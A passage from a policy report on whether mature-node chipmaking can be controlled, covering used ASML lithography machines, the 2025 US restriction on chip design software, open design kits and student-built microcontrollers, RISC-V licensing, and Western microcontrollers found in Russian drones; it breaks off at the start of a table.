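A used lithography machine needs a cleanroom, a stable floor, and engineers who can reassemble and align it. ASML refurbishes some used machines before they are resold. Its *Refurbished systems* describes how engineers at its factory in Linkou, Taiwan, take a machine apart into modules, repair and test each one, and reassemble them. The refurbished machine meets its original specifications and carries a new warranty. A buyer who gets a machine directly from another chipmaker may pay less but has no such guarantee.

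ASML keeps more than 2,000 service parts available for its PAS, XT and NXT machines. When a supplier is about to stop making a part, ASML can place a large final order. It also takes parts from machines that customers have retired, looks for compatible substitutes, and redesigns parts. Electronic parts cause the most trouble because they become obsolete fastest, so keeping old chipmaking machines running depends partly on a supply of old chips.

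Software can also tie a used machine's buyer to the original manufacturer, which may license it only to the first owner or charge the new owner for updates and optional features. The manufacturer has less power over an old machine that already runs well and seldom needs updates.

Process knowledge does not come with the machine. A wafer may go through hundreds of steps over several months, and engineers have to find settings for each step that work with all the others. Soviet factories acquired thousands of Western chipmaking tools and still had poor yields. Texas Instruments could equip a factory with a memory maker's tools because it already knew how to make analog chips. China has many engineers with similar experience at mature nodes, so the need for process knowledge is a much smaller obstacle there than it was in the Soviet Union.

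### Old parts in a Chinese EUV prototype

The strongest claim about the used market is that parts from older machines went into a Chinese prototype of an EUV lithography machine, a type ASML has never sold to China. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) summarises a December 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that former ASML engineers working under false names built the prototype partly with components from older ASML machines. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the project also used parts from old Nikon and Canon machines, and buyers often found used equipment at Chinese auctions, including on Alibaba's auction site.

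The prototype works well enough for testing, but it is far less sophisticated than ASML's machines. TrendForce (2025) attributes the gap largely to the difficulty of obtaining precision optics like those Germany's Carl Zeiss makes for ASML. According to Daily Sabah, the Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. These articles all repeat one investigation that relied on anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. A later Reuters article still described the machine as years from production, but also cited a source who said China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines.

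If the account is right, the trade in old parts can help even a project that Western governments are trying hard to stop. The account is only indirect evidence about mature nodes. A prototype needs each part once, while a factory needs replacements for years. But a company making 90-nanometre microcontrollers can buy a complete machine that already does the job, so it does not have to invent one from salvaged parts or develop optics, the step that is holding up the EUV project.

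### Service and parts as a point of control

A government has only one chance to block a machine's sale, but it has many chances to block its servicing. ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. The MATCH Act's servicing restrictions would exploit fabs' dependence on this support.

This form of control would work best on newer immersion machines, which depend most on the manufacturer, and least well on the oldest machines. Hofman describes the PAS 5500 as small, simple and robust. Independent dealers stock parts for old tools, and other repairers can strip retired machines for parts, as ASML does. Experienced engineers can keep an old machine running without the manufacturer, though perhaps with more breakdowns and lower output.

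If ASML's systems are 12 years old on average, a 95% survival rate implies that only about 0.4% leave service each year with normal support. Without support, they would fail sooner, but large stocks of spare parts could delay this for years. A fab could buy its other equipment used or from Chinese manufacturers.

A government could not end support for old machines everywhere without hurting sensor and power-chip makers in allied countries, which use them too. It would have to distinguish between owners and track resales, including sales of parts. That might be practical for immersion machines, because there are fewer of them and ASML services many. It would be much harder for a 30-year-old i-line machine on its third owner, though such a machine can still print most layers of a simple motor controller.

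## Open chip design kits and the 2025 restriction on design software

A fab needs a chip's complete design, including all its wiring, before it can make the chip. Engineers produce these designs with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and three companies sell most of it. In May 2025 the United States restricted their sales to China, then lifted the restriction within six weeks. A simple chip does not necessarily need their software, because free programs and published manufacturing data are now available for several older processes.

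### From description to layout

The designer of a digital chip first writes code that describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. One line might add the latest error to a running total, as a PID controller does for its integral term. Synthesis software turns that line into standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. For 16-bit numbers, it might use 16 cells that each add a pair of bits and 16 more that each store one bit of the total. Place-and-route software then arranges the cells in rows and draws the metal wires between them.

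Timing analysis software then checks how fast the circuit can run. If a carried digit has to pass through all 16 adders and each takes half a nanosecond, the sum takes 8 nanoseconds, so the clock cannot run faster than 125 MHz. Physical verification software checks that the layout matches the intended circuit and follows the fab's rules on the width and spacing of shapes. The designer then sends the finished file to the fab, a step called tape-out.

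Chip design software needs a process design kit (PDK) for the fab's particular process. The kit contains rules for the shapes in the chip's layout, models of how the transistors behave and, usually, a library of standard cells. Fabs normally give it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Three suppliers

Synopsys had 32% of the world EDA market in 2024, Cadence 29% and Siemens 13%, according to TrendForce. The squares of those shares add up to 2,034, which is above the American threshold for high concentration (1,800) even without the smaller firms. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three companies' combined share above 85%, including Ansys, a simulation company Synopsys bought in 2025.

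The markets for individual design steps are even more concentrated. Kundojjala and colleagues put Synopsys's share at about 85% for synthesis and over 90% for timing checks, and Siemens's share at over 85% for physical verification. Foundries reinforce these positions by telling customers which checking programs to use. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all want layouts that have passed Siemens's Calibre. A designer who switches synthesis programs has to repeat every later step.

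Software also looked easier to cut off than machinery. Most customers now rent it for a fixed period and lose access when they stop paying, whereas a lithography machine keeps working after its maker has left. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens, though German, runs its chip design software business largely from the United States. Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025) cites a Xinhua figure that the three companies had more than 70% of the Chinese market.

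Suppliers nominally know who their customers are, but restricted sales still happen. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent restricted products 56 times to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, according to BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Cadence admitted that employees of the subsidiary had done so knowingly, and BIS fined the company $95 million.

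### The restriction of 2025

American controls on design software had previously concentrated on advanced chips. In August 2022, the United States restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type that leading-edge fabs were about to adopt (Caixin Global, 2025). In late May 2025, the Commerce Department sent letters requiring a licence for two broad categories of EDA software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The government had typically used such letters to stop sales to particular organisations, but these treated the whole country as a risk, so they also affected companies designing cheap controllers.

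Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and new orders, and disabled its customer support portal there. It also suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025). In the previous financial year, China had provided about 16% of Synopsys's revenue ($989.5 million) and 12% of Cadence's ($550 million), according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). Investors expected Chinese competitors to gain. Shares in two of them, Primarius and Semitronix, rose by 20% in a day (Liao, *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*, 2025).

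Washington had imposed the restriction in retaliation for China's controls on rare earths and magnets, which were holding up American and other manufacturers. China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. After talks in London, China agreed to speed up its export approvals and the United States agreed to withdraw several countermeasures (Liu, *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks*). A source familiar with the American discussions told Reuters that Washington had "escalated to de-escalate" (Business Day, *US lifts chip software, ethane curbs as China trade war eases*, 2025). The Commerce Department rescinded the restriction on 2 July, 40 days after the first letters, and all three companies began restoring access.

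Forty days is too short to show whether Chinese companies could have managed without American software. The letters barred updates and support but did not stop companies from using copies already installed in China, so a company with a long licence could carry on with its current design. Synopsys' revenue for the quarter fell short of analysts' estimates, and its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, partly blamed the restriction for disrupting the start of new designs in China, according to Reuters. He also blamed problems at a large foundry customer.

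China already had substitute design software for mature nodes. TechNode (2025) counted at least 60 Chinese EDA companies, more than in the rest of the world combined, and found that the tools they had successfully demonstrated to customers were mainly for analog chips or mature nodes. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys' Chinese revenue, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year as controls tightened and local firms gained share at mature nodes. But in October 2026 Synopsys was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it build automated design tools for customers in China, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026).

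### Open kits and free software

In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American foundry, published a design kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which anyone could download without signing anything. GlobalFoundries later opened a kit for a 180-nanometre process, and IHP, a German research institute with its own fab, opened one for 130 nanometres. Chinese developers have published a kit for a 55-nanometre process at the foundry ICsprout. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a free online course in China, "One Student One Chip", in which participants take a processor from description to layout.

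Free programs exist for each main step of digital design. Yosys does synthesis, OpenROAD does placement and routing, and Verilator simulates the circuit before anyone pays to make it. Magic and Netgen check the layout. OpenLane links such programs so a designer can go from a description of the circuit to a finished layout with a few commands.

Users can also improve the published kits. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students* (Gürkaynak and Studer, 2026) describes a course at the Swiss university ETH Zurich in which 19 students designed 220 new standard cells for IHP's process. In one test circuit, their cells reduced area by 35% and energy use by 39% at almost the same speed.

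Open design software is better suited to old nodes than new ones. Basilisk, a chip that can run Linux, is the largest its designers knew of that was made entirely with open designs, open tools and a published design kit. It measures 34 square millimetres and runs at 62 MHz. To build it, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (*Basilisk*, 2025) had to rework the synthesis software, which more than doubled the design's predicted speed. They accept that open tools still lag behind commercial ones. *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (2026) identifies the shortage of state-of-the-art tools as an obstacle to competitive designs at advanced nodes.

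### A microcontroller from two students

In November 2024 two bachelor's students at ETH Zurich sent IHP the layout of a microcontroller called MLEM. They had completed the physical design in eight weeks, starting from Croc, an open microcontroller design, and adding circuits for serial communication and controlling coloured lights. In *Croc*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) report that an ordinary desktop computer from around 2015 could produce the layout in under an hour.

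Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2026), in *HyperCroc*, tested MLEM's processor, memory and basic peripherals and found that they all worked at 72 MHz. Zelioli, Sauter and colleagues (2026), in *Croc*, later measured it running at 82 MHz and using 52 milliwatts, which they consider comparable to commercial chips made with similar processes.

| | MLEM | Pixhawk 6X input/output microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
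| Clock speed | 72–82 MHz | 24 MHz |
| Working memory | 24 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes |
| Permanent memory for the program | None | Built-in flash |

A drone's basic control loops need about 2 million operations a second. Even if each operation took ten clock cycles, the loops would use only 28% of MLEM's cycles at 72 MHz. The chip measures 5 square millimetres, so even a small production line could make it in large numbers.

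A German government project paid for the manufacturing. A rough commercial price is $7 a chip. Wafer.space, a Singapore-based service that uses GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process, initially charged $7,000 for 1,000 finished chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. At that price, six controllers for a drone would cost $42. That is far more than ordinary microcontrollers, which cost around a dollar each, but not enough to stop somebody who wanted a few hundred drones without gates.

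MLEM's success was not unusual. In spring 2025, 65 students at ETH Zurich worked on 33 chips based on Croc, and 30 of them reached a layout that a fab could manufacture. The university had enough money to make five. By August 2026, more than 140 students had taken part, according to PULP Platform (2026), the research group behind the design.

### What the open route lacks

MLEM loses its program when the power goes off. Commercial microcontrollers keep theirs in flash memory on the same chip, which requires a carefully designed memory block that the open kits do not supply. HyperCroc, the successor to MLEM's design, connects to a separate flash chip. This adds a component but is acceptable for a drone builder.

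Analog circuits are another gap, because synthesis software only produces digital logic. A motor controller usually has to measure currents and voltages, so an engineer has to design its analog-to-digital converter largely by hand. Kundojjala and colleagues see no credible competitor to Cadence's Virtuoso, the standard program for this work. Free alternatives exist, but they come with far fewer proven circuits. Here too, a builder can buy a separate converter.

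Carmakers would not accept such a chip. Under the usual industry standard, AEC-Q100, a supplier typically has to run 231 chips from three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, among many other tests. A student project that receives a few dozen chips does not have enough to test. Carmakers insist on these tests, but nobody requires them for a home-made drone.

The designer also needs a fab willing to make the chip. Efabless, the American company that developed OpenLane, collected small designs from many customers and had them made on shared SkyWater wafers, which spread the cost. It shut down in early 2025, citing "funding challenges" (Halfacree, *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*). At the time, Tiny Tapeout, which combines hundreds of hobbyists' and students' circuits on one chip, had one batch waiting for packaging and another still in the fab (Tiny Tapeout,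 *Efabless shuts down*).

Replacements appeared within months. Two people from the open-chip community started ChipFoundry to restore access to SkyWater's process, though a run would go ahead only if customers filled at least half the places, according to Tiny Tapeout. Cadence, one of the three dominant EDA companies, started a similar service. Tim Ansell, who had organised Google's free production runs, founded wafer.space. Designs for its first run included an open clone of the Z80, the processor that East Germany copied. Tiny Tapeout later confirmed in *wafer.space GF180* that its own chip from the service worked.

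There are few of these services, and each depends on a fab that could refuse the work. Under IHP's terms, for example, Tiny Tapeout could ship chips only to the European Union or Switzerland. Western governments could probably stop all of these services from supplying a suspicious customer. They could not stop Chinese fabs, which have their own design kits and plenty of mature-node capacity.

### Whether a control on design could stop a controller

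A ban on commercial EDA software would make it somewhat harder to design simple controllers, but would not prevent it. Two students have made a microcontroller without such software, and Chinese companies have commercial substitutes for the same nodes. Governments cannot recall the free programs or the published kits. OpenLane survived the failure of Efabless because other developers could continue it from the public code, now under the name LibreLane.

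The ban would also not affect any existing design. A fab that has the layout of a working microcontroller can keep making the chip for decades, as the Kvazar plant did with the Soviet 580, without using design software again. The ban would affect leading-edge chips more because their designers need new tools for each generation.

EDA companies could try to enforce proof-gating by making their software reject any controller design that lacked a gate. The software would have to tell controllers apart from other circuits, and a user of Yosys or OpenROAD could delete the check. A rule for fabs would be harder to avoid. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes this approach for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that fabs must presume certain advanced logic chips to be restricted data-centre chips,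 and that they have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer lacks official approval. A similar rule for microcontrollers would require checking designs at every mature-node fab, including those in China.

### An inspectable gate

Open design is more useful to people who want to build a gate. A government has little use for a proof-checking chip if it suspects the supplier of hiding a bypass in it. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Basilisk* that open descriptions, tools and kits make the whole path from description to layout auditable. Inspectors from rival countries could read the gate's description, run the same software on their own computers and compare the resulting layout with the file that went to the fab.

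They would still need to know that the fab had made the design in the file. They could open some chips and photograph them layer by layer, which is easier at 130 nanometres than at 3, but a fab might change how a few transistors behave by altering their impurities, without changing their shape. Inspecting a sample also reveals little about the chips that nobody opened. Closed designs have all of these weaknesses too.

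The missing flash memory is a bigger problem for the gate than for an ungated motor controller, which can load its program from a separate chip. The gate has to keep its specification and secret keys where an attacker cannot replace or read them. Other permanent storage, such as fuses that the manufacturer burns once, could hold a key. One of the five student chips sent for manufacture in 2025 already had a circuit to speed up elliptic-curve cryptography, which a gate could use to verify signatures. But anyone who can inspect the design can remove the gate from a copy and produce a new layout within the hour.

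## RISC-V microcontrollers and processor licensing

Most companies that design microcontrollers license the processor inside, usually from Arm, a British company controlled by Japan's SoftBank. This could make Arm a chokepoint for cheap microcontrollers, but designers can now use RISC-V, a free alternative. One Chinese RISC-V microcontroller sells for about ten US cents.

### Instruction sets and cores

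An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out and the bit pattern for each. To add the latest error to a running total, a RISC-V processor might read a 32-bit instruction. Seventeen of the bits mean "add", and three groups of five give the locations of the two numbers and the result. An Arm processor would read the same bits as a different command or an invalid one. Programmers seldom see these patterns because a compiler produces them from a language such as C, but a compiled program runs only on processors with the instruction set it was compiled for.

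A core is a circuit that carries out instructions. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, designers of general-purpose processors typically license an existing instruction set from Arm or Intel, while makers of AI chips usually use their own.

### What an Arm licence controls

Arm licenses finished cores, such as the Cortex-M family for microcontrollers. It also sells architecture licences, which let customers design their own cores to run Arm software. Customers traditionally pay an upfront fee and a royalty on every chip. Abbey's *Flexible Licensing, Boundless Innovation* describes two newer subscriptions. Total Access includes the right to manufacture. Flexible Access lets customers try many cores and pay licence fees only for those in the final design, when they are ready to manufacture it. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026)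 reports 56 Total Access and 329 Flexible Access licences at the end of March 2026.

Arm could refuse a licence to anyone who would not include a proof gate, or write the requirement into its contracts. Because Arm collects royalties, its customers also have to report how many chips they sell, though not which machines the chips end up in.

Enforcing a contract can be slow. In March 2022 Arm terminated the architecture licence of Nuvia, a start-up that Qualcomm had bought, because Nuvia had not obtained Arm's consent to transfer the licence. Arm then sued to make the two companies destroy the technology Nuvia had developed under the licence. A jury largely sided with Qualcomm in December 2024, and a Delaware judge dismissed the remaining claim in September 2025 (Sbeglia Nin, 2025, *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case*). Arm's appeal was still pending in May 2026, and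 Qualcomm had meanwhile brought the disputed processors to market.

Governments can also use export law against the licensor. Arm needs American or British export licences to supply some high-performance processors to China, so it has offered Chinese customers cores below the performance thresholds. Microcontroller cores are so far below those thresholds that a government would need an entirely different rule to stop their export.

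Arm's leverage over microcontrollers had limits even before RISC-V. SemiAccurate describes an older type of licence that let a customer keep designing chips around one core indefinitely, which suited products with very long lives. Arm cannot end such a licence just by declining to renew it. Several Chinese companies also sell chips that closely imitate STMicroelectronics' popular STM32F103, an Arm-based microcontroller. WCH, the company behind the ten-cent chip, has sold one version with an Arm core and another with a RISC-V core and much the same surrounding circuits. Arm also had trouble controlling its Chinese affiliate, Arm China, whose board voted in 2020 to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu. He kept the company's official seal and stayed for almost two years.

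### A free standard

Krste Asanović and two students at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010 because they did not want to depend on a proprietary instruction set. They published the first manual in 2011. A foundation took over the standard in 2015 and became a Swiss association, RISC-V International, in 2020. CSET says the foundation moved partly to protect itself from geopolitical disputes over chips. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying or asking permission, so no licensor can refuse a licence or require a gate by contract.

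The standard is only a document, so a company still needs a working core. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that testing a new core was a serious obstacle, and that this led many companies to license proven RISC-V cores from commercial suppliers. A government could put pressure on those suppliers, but complete cores are also free to download. One of them, Ibex, is the processor in OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. MLEM, the ETH Zurich students' microcontroller, also uses a published RISC-V core.

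Espressif, a Shanghai company known for cheap Wi-Fi chips, used RISC-V to replace an American supplier. Its earlier chips had Xtensa cores from Tensilica, which Cadence bought in 2013. In 2020 it introduced the ESP32-C3, its first Wi-Fi chip with a RISC-V main processor, and most of its new chips since then have used RISC-V. Its programming kit supports both instruction sets, so customers can often recompile a program instead of rewriting it.

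### A ten-cent microcontroller

WCH launched the CH32V003 in October 2022. CNX Software's *10 cents CH32V003 RISC-V MCU offers 2KB SRAM, 16KB flash* (2022) gives its price as under 10 cents in quantity. The chips cost more in small orders, and *WCH(Jiangsu Qin Heng) CH32V003F4U6*, a listing from the Chinese distributor LCSC, shows a price of about 24 cents each for five and 19 cents each for 50.

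The table compares it with two microcontrollers that have Arm's small Cortex-M0+ core. The prices are approximate and apply to large orders.

| | WCH CH32V003 | STMicroelectronics STM32C011F4 | Puya PY32F002A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Arm | Arm |
| Clock speed | 48 MHz | 48 MHz | 24 MHz |
| Working memory | 2 kilobytes | 6 kilobytes | 3 kilobytes |
| Program memory | 16 kilobytes | 16 kilobytes | 20 kilobytes |
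| Analog-to-digital converter | 10-bit | 12-bit | 12-bit |
| Price | Under 10 cents | About 25 cents | About 10 cents |

RISC-V is probably not the main reason WCH's CH32V003 is cheap, because Puya, another Chinese company, sells an Arm-based chip for about the same price. Arm earned $2.6 billion in royalties in its 2026 financial year, according to heise online's *ARM* (2026). If its customers shipped 30 billion chips, the average royalty was about 9 cents, but royalties are far higher on phone and server processors than on microcontrollers. A 2% royalty on a ten-cent chip would be a fifth of a cent. RISC-V matters more because WCH designed the core itself and doesn't need anyone's permission to sell it.

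That core, the QingKe V2A, is very simple. WCH's *CH32V003数据手册* (2024), the chip's data sheet, gives its instruction set as RV32EC. "RV32" means 32-bit RISC-V, "E" means 16 registers (internal storage locations) instead of the usual 32, and "C" adds short versions of common instructions to save memory. Like the Intel 8080, the core has no multiplication instruction, so it has to multiply in software. If each multiplication takes 200 cycles, the nine in a drone's three PID loops take 1,800. With another 1,000 cycles for everything else in the loops, 1,000 updates a second would use 2.8 million cycles a second, or about 6% of the chip's capacity. That estimate leaves out sensor filtering and tilt estimation, and the chip has only 2 kilobytes of working memory, so a drone builder would normally choose a larger chip as the main processor.

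The CH32V003 is better suited to running a single motor. It has a timer for motor control, an amplifier that can boost the signal from a current sensor, and a rated temperature range of −40 to 85 °C. It could run a fan, a small pump, a toy or one of a drone's motor speed controllers. Four chips would cost less than a dollar, even at LCSC's unit price for an order of five.

A manufacturer may not have to redesign its circuit board to use a RISC-V microcontroller. RISC-V International's *EEVblog 1524* (2023) calls one such chip a pin-for-pin alternative to the STM8S003 at a third of the price. The manufacturer would still have to recompile and partly rewrite its program, because the STM8S003, an 8-bit STMicroelectronics chip, uses that company's own instruction set.

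### Counting RISC-V chips

In the most recent forecast, the SHD Group, a Californian consultancy, expects annual shipments of RISC-V chips to reach 35.9 billion by 2031. RISC-V International's *Behind The Scenes of SHD Group's 2026 RISC-V Market Forecast* (2026) explains the method. For almost 60 kinds of product, SHD estimates how many units manufacturers ship, which chips they contain, and how many of those chips have a RISC-V core. For example, if carmakers built 80 million cars with 40 microcontrollers each, and 5% of the microcontrollers used RISC-V, that would add 160 million chips to the total. SHD also held more than 70 interviews with suppliers, but the RISC-V share remains the hardest number to check.

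In October 2025, Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V set to announce 25 percent market penetration* gave SHD's forecast for 2031 as just over 21 billion units. The forecast rose by about 70% over the next eight months, which SHD attributes to better data from Chinese companies. According to the Tom's Hardware article, it was unclear whether the 25% share in its title referred to all processors or only to the markets RISC-V had entered.

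Figures for past shipments are also uncertain. TechHQ's *Here's why restricting China from RISC-V tech would hurt the US* puts shipments in 2022 alone at more than 10 billion chips, half of them from China. Gwennap's *RISC-V Is The New AI* gives 10 billion as the total number of cores companies had ever shipped, and notes that nobody can verify this because most users do not report their shipments. Core counts can be much higher than chip counts. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, but at 10 to 40 per GPU, they went into perhaps 25 to 100 million chips. Valerio's *RISC-V Pivots from Academia to Industrial Heavyweight* (2026) still gives China half of shipments.

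### American proposals to restrict RISC-V

In October 2023 several members of Congress, including Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner, urged the Biden administration to act against China's use of RISC-V. An industry critic quoted by TechCentral compared a restriction to a ban on working on the internet. In November, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) asked the Commerce Department to require any American to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V. The committee wanted to see what American companies were sharing and to stop them from passing on their expertise.

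The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

Warner (2025) proposed something narrower in a letter to BIS on 30 September 2025. He wrote that Chinese firms held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, and that two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the US Entity List. He asked BIS to consider its "deemed export" powers when American companies contribute to projects that such firms help to govern. Under those powers, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export. He also asked for guidance on which open-source groups American companies should join. No restriction on RISC-V appears to have followed by early December 2026.

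Opponents reply that nobody can take back a published standard. CSET adds that BIS cannot stop a Swiss association from publishing new versions or admitting Chinese members. BIS can only restrict Americans, and if they left, Chinese companies would have more influence. In 2019, controls on Huawei similarly drove American firms out of telecommunications standards groups, and BIS had to create an exemption. CSET would rather the government support American work on RISC-V.

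Restrictions might still slow China's work on advanced processors, which benefit from new extensions for AI and security, but would have almost no effect on microcontrollers. The CH32V003 needs only a small, old part of the standard, and WCH launched it while the "E" variant was still officially a draft.

### Software, safety and habit

Arm's best remaining protection is the work required to switch away from it. Arm says more than 22 million software developers work with its technology. To change instruction sets, a company has to recompile its programs, replace any parts written for the old processor, and test everything again. According to GfxSpeak's *Q2'26 RISC-V Market Update from Jon Peddie Research* (2026), poor software support once made the free standard expensive to use, but this changed first in embedded controllers. RISC-V microcontrollers also differ from one another more than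 software developers would like. In January 2026, RISC-V International had only a draft of a common microcontroller profile, which it expected to complete that year.

Carmakers will probably adopt RISC-V more slowly because they want evidence that a processor detects its own faults and that its compiler and other tools are reliable. Certified RISC-V cores exist, but RISC-V International was still working on its functional safety standards at the start of 2026. SHD expects cars to account for 2.2% of RISC-V chip revenue in 2026 and 3.9% in 2031. Infineon, a German company that RISC-V International calls the leading maker of car chips, announced in March 2025 that it would base future car microcontrollers on RISC-V. It still sells models with Arm cores and its own TriCore design.

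Because of these costs, many established manufacturers would accept a gate in their Arm cores rather than switch. The costs would matter much less to someone building a new machine to avoid the gate, who would have no old software to convert and no carmaker's requirements to meet. A simple pump controller needs only a few kilobytes of code, which free compilers can build for either Arm or RISC-V.

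RISC-V could also help a government that wanted to supply gates. OpenTitan already handles secure start-up and cryptographic keys, and its production chip has the built-in flash memory that the open design kits lack. Production began in early 2025, and Google planned to put the chips in Chromebooks and data centres. A gate based on OpenTitan would still need a proof checker.

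## Microcontroller vendors and Russia's access to their chips

Fabs that can make microcontrollers are spread around the world, but most microcontrollers are sold under the brands of a few companies. These vendors decide what goes into a chip, whichever fab makes it. A government that could not reach every fab might therefore order the vendors to build in a proof gate. Since 2022, Western governments have relied on chip vendors to keep chips out of Russian weapons.

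### The largest vendors

Germany's Infineon had 23.2% of the $22.1 billion microcontroller market in 2025, according to Omdia estimates cited in heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. NXP of the Netherlands, Renesas of Japan, STMicroelectronics of Switzerland and Microchip of the United States came next, and the five together had about 80%. Texas Instruments and many other companies shared the rest. If the four companies behind Infineon were equal in size, the market would score about 1,350 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index, below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

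The market for vehicle microcontrollers is more concentrated. Infineon's share rose by 3.9 percentage points to 36.0% in 2025, according to TechInsights figures published by Infineon (2026). That share alone adds 1,296 points to the index, and if four rivals held 12% each, the total would pass the threshold. The market for all car chips is less concentrated, with the five largest suppliers holding a combined 47%, according to TechInsights' *Semiconductor Supplier Shares 2024*.

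All five leading microcontroller vendors are headquartered in countries that restrict exports to Russia, so a joint rule would need agreement only between the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. The rule could also cover chips made in China for these vendors. STMicroelectronics already uses the Chinese foundry Hua Hong, and Infineon plans to have some 40-nanometre car microcontrollers made and packaged in China from 2027, according to SMM's *Infineon Unveils MCU Market Growth & Local Production Plans at 2026 Forum* (2026).

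Chinese vendors are fairly small but growing. KrASIA's *China's chipmakers look to Hong Kong listings to fuel global growth* cites a ranking that put GigaDevice among the world's ten largest microcontroller vendors in 2024. Domestic products made up about 18% of the automotive-grade microcontrollers in China in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Electronica Shanghai*. The Chinese government wants 100% of carmakers' chips to be domestic by 2027, up from a goal of 25% in 2025, though Hazarika and Zhang (2025) note that the new target is not mandatory. Revenue figures understate how many chips the smaller vendors sell. If their chips cost half as much on average as other vendors' chips, smaller vendors with 20% of revenue would sell a third of all microcontrollers.

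### The restrictions on Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports of chips and many other goods to Russia. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) puts their coalition at 39 members. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also drew up a common high-priority list of 50 customs codes, covering the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes the list's tiers.

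| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as radio and satellite-navigation equipment |
| 3.A | Discrete components such as single transistors, navigation equipment, digital cameras |
| 3.B | Mechanical and optical parts, such as bearings |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools |

Microcontrollers are in tier 1 of the list, under a customs code for processors and controllers that also includes much more powerful chips. Hayes reports that the list covered more than 90% of the components in a sample that included a Russian cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and Shahed-type drones. Before the war, export officials had little interest in many of these parts. American rules classified some of them as low-technology consumer goods, which exporters could send to most buyers without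 a licence.

### The chips inside the weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022) reports at least 450 types of foreign component. American companies appeared to have made 317 of the 450, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Two American companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western components (Reuters, via HeraldLIVE, 2022). Russia had probably built most of these systems before the new export controls could take effect. A photograph in the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments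 chip dated 1988 in one of the missiles.

Later investigators could look for chips made after the controls began. Between February 2022 and April 2025, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Hayes reports that, in a sample of 3,211, Russian companies had made 36% of the components in Russian missiles but only 7% of those in Russian drones. In 20 drones of the Shahed type, which Iran designed and Russia now also builds, the investigators could identify the brands of more than 1,400 components, and all but 15 of these were foreign.

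Ukrainian military intelligence's public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons in November 2026. *Sanctions Circumvention* (Shkurenko, 2026), a presentation from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, attributes about 68% of the roughly 5,800 components recorded by June to American companies. Conflict Armament Research found American brands on only a third of the components in Russian weapons, but its total includes Russian parts and parts of unknown origin. All these samples depend on what survives an explosion and reaches investigators, and some of the brand marks are counterfeit.

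The newest drones contain very recent chips. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian drone, that Ukraine shot down on 12 August 2026. All twelve of its foreign parts with readable dates were from 2024 or later, and seven were from 2026. One was a microcontroller with STMicroelectronics markings from early February 2026. In the about six months before Ukraine shot the drone down, the chip had gone from a packaging plant in Malaysia to a Russian drone factory.

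Chinese parts have become more common in the older Shahed-type drones, but less so in the new jet-powered models. The counts in the table come from Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, in Ukrinform's *Presidential Envoy*, and from Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*.

| Drone | Foreign parts identified | American | Chinese |
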